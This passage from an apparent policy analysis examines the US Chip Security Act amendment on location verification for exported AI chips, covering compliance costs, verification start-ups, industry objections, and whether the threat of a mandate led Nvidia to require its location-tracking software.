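The amendment's research provision is also modest. Its examples include updating threat models, defining terms for tracing components and setting up databases. These would help with standards but would not fund a prototype or a laboratory that tests chips by attacking them. The incentives are just as vague. Commerce could recommend easier exports to countries where chips carry approved mechanisms, much as CNAS proposed in 2024, but a recommendation would not guarantee chipmakers easier exports.

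Companies would therefore bear most of the cost. The amendment exempts manufacturers that make chips to other companies' designs, so designers and exporters such as Nvidia and AMD would mainly be the ones required to add a mechanism. Data-centre operators would pay for inspections and for staff to answer queries. Customers would probably bear some of the costs through higher prices.

Inspections could be cheap for large sites. If an inspector charged $20,000 per visit, four visits a year would cost $8 per GPU at a site with 10,000 GPUs and $800 per GPU at a site with 100, so small operators would have a much stronger reason to use software. Commerce could also vary its requirements by region and company. It might accept a signed statement from a large American cloud company in Ireland but require frequent location checks from a little-known operator in Malaysia.

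### Start-ups that sell verification

Investors can also bet on a mandate by funding start-ups such as Lucid Computing, which sells location verification for AI chips. A binding rule would give these companies customers who currently have little reason to pay. It is unclear how much venture capital Lucid and its competitors have raised specifically for this work, or how many paying customers they have.

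The amendment would give start-ups an opening, because it accepts ping-based checks through a "trusted landmark server" without specifying who must run it. But Nvidia has a large advantage, since its software is free and it can refuse to supply neoclouds that do not use it. A start-up would have to offer something Nvidia does not, such as coverage of chips from several manufacturers, a second opinion for governments on readings from a company that profits from each sale, or evidence that its checks survive professional attacks.

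A rough calculation shows how much depends on the details of the rule. Suppose exporters ship 3 million AI chips a year, and a start-up hopes to check a third of them at $10 each. It would earn $10 million a year, and investors might value it at ten times that, or $100 million. If they see a 70% chance of a mandate and a 30% chance that the rule leaves room for independent verifiers, the company is worth about $21 million to them today. With a 10% chance of a mandate, which might have seemed reasonable in 2024, it would be worth only $3 million.

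Judging by these invented numbers, the second probability now seems to be the larger risk. The bill's progress made a mandate much more likely, but the start-ups' potential sales fell because the amendment accepts inspections and Nvidia offers a free service. TamperSec depends less on Congress, because AI developers may also buy its enclosures.

### Industry objections and the sponsors' replies

American chipmakers mostly let their trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, argue against the bill in public. The association called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman. But a group of companies in the industry wrote to Congress in June 2026 to support the bill.

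Nvidia's conduct has weakened the claim of infeasibility. Eastland notes that the company had also made that claim, yet it promoted Fleet Intelligence as a "new piece of technology" after Huang's Senate hearing. The association could still be right about security, because Nvidia has shown only that it can collect location data from willing customers, which is much easier than getting reliable data from a smuggler. The sponsors' best reply is that Huizenga's text asks only for what is feasible and lets companies use inspections instead.

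The columnist's main argument is about foreign competition. In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. He fears that buyers of AI chips will also avoid American products, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

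The satellite case is a reasonable warning, but satellite makers needed American permission for every sale that included an American part, whereas the Chip Security Act mainly requires sellers to know where their chips have gone. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence because they cover sales inside China, where the United States already restricts Nvidia's best chips. They are of little use in predicting whether a data centre in France or Indonesia would reject a chip because of a location check.

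Nvidia also has less to lose in China than it once did. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there in the three months to October 2026, less than 3% of what its data-centre business earned worldwide in the previous quarter. The company has told investors to expect nothing more from there. The main risk is in other countries, where nobody has measured how customers would respond.

The sponsors argue that the bill could lead to more exports, and the 2025 text suggests that better detection of smuggling would allow larger and faster shipments to allies. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the aim was to have every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The competitiveness waiver addresses the columnist's point more directly, but to use it Commerce would have to show Congress, with detailed figures, that its other export powers had failed to solve the problem.

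### Did the threat of a mandate make Nvidia pay?

The dates fit the theory that companies act early to forestall or shape a law. Nvidia revealed its location software seven months after the bill appeared and made enrolment compulsory for some customers when the bill was close to passing. But the threat of a mandate explains some of Nvidia's decisions better than others.

The prospect of a US mandate explains the basic software least well. Nvidia based Fleet Intelligence partly on its experience with hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud, and tested it with the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. Most of the new features in versions 1.1 to 1.9 help operators find faults, sort alerts or read charts. Customers who lose money whenever a GPU breaks down would have wanted those features even if no legislation had been proposed.

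The location function is harder to explain commercially, because a large operator usually knows where its data centres are, though it may like to see its whole fleet on one map. Nvidia had also demonstrated the function privately for months before releasing it, while Congress was considering the bill. This suggests that Nvidia wanted to show officials what was possible, though reports do not say who saw the demonstrations.

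Commercial value cannot explain why Nvidia requires customers to install its free tool, because those who find it useful would install it anyway. The threat of a mandate is a plausible reason, since the requirement applies only outside the United States, as the act would, and a company that already collects location data could argue for a lenient rule. But fear of further smuggling cases explains the requirement about as well. C4ADS linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities were investigating over suspected chip diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang has said there is no evidence of diversion.

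Political scrutiny probably determined the timing of the November announcement. Huang had resigned as chief executive after reports of a relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China, and had just returned after 11 days away. Beijing called the espionage allegation unfounded. Nvidia announced the requirement the day before he was due to face three House committees, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*. Alex Jacquez of the think tank Groundwork Collaborative had already asked how much of Nvidia's earlier compliance announcement was "theater", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. The hearings can't fully explain the requirement, however, because Nvidia had already made enrolment a condition of partnership in Southeast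 Asia.

The remote-access rules, which were already binding, are another possible cause. A cloud company that has to prove who uses its chips also needs reliable records of which chips it has and where they are. Engadget mentions a Financial Times report that Nvidia had blocked shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Blocking sales costs far more than distributing free software, so Nvidia was evidently worried about enforcement under existing law as well as the new bill.

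The prospect of a mandate probably encouraged Nvidia to add location data and to make some customers share it, but the monitoring software would probably have existed anyway. AMD would be a useful comparison because the same bill would apply to it, but it has not had the same scandal. If AMD also made location checks compulsory for foreign cloud companies, there would be a much stronger case that the prospect of a mandate caused the change. It is unclear whether AMD plans to do this.

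The known spending has gone to the cheapest kind of governance feature. The act as amended gives Nvidia little reason to pay for more, since the company could comply through inspections and software on existing chips. The first stage would not require protection against an operator who alters the agent or extracts a key. A chipmaker that built such protection early would be preparing for a second stage that Commerce may never order.
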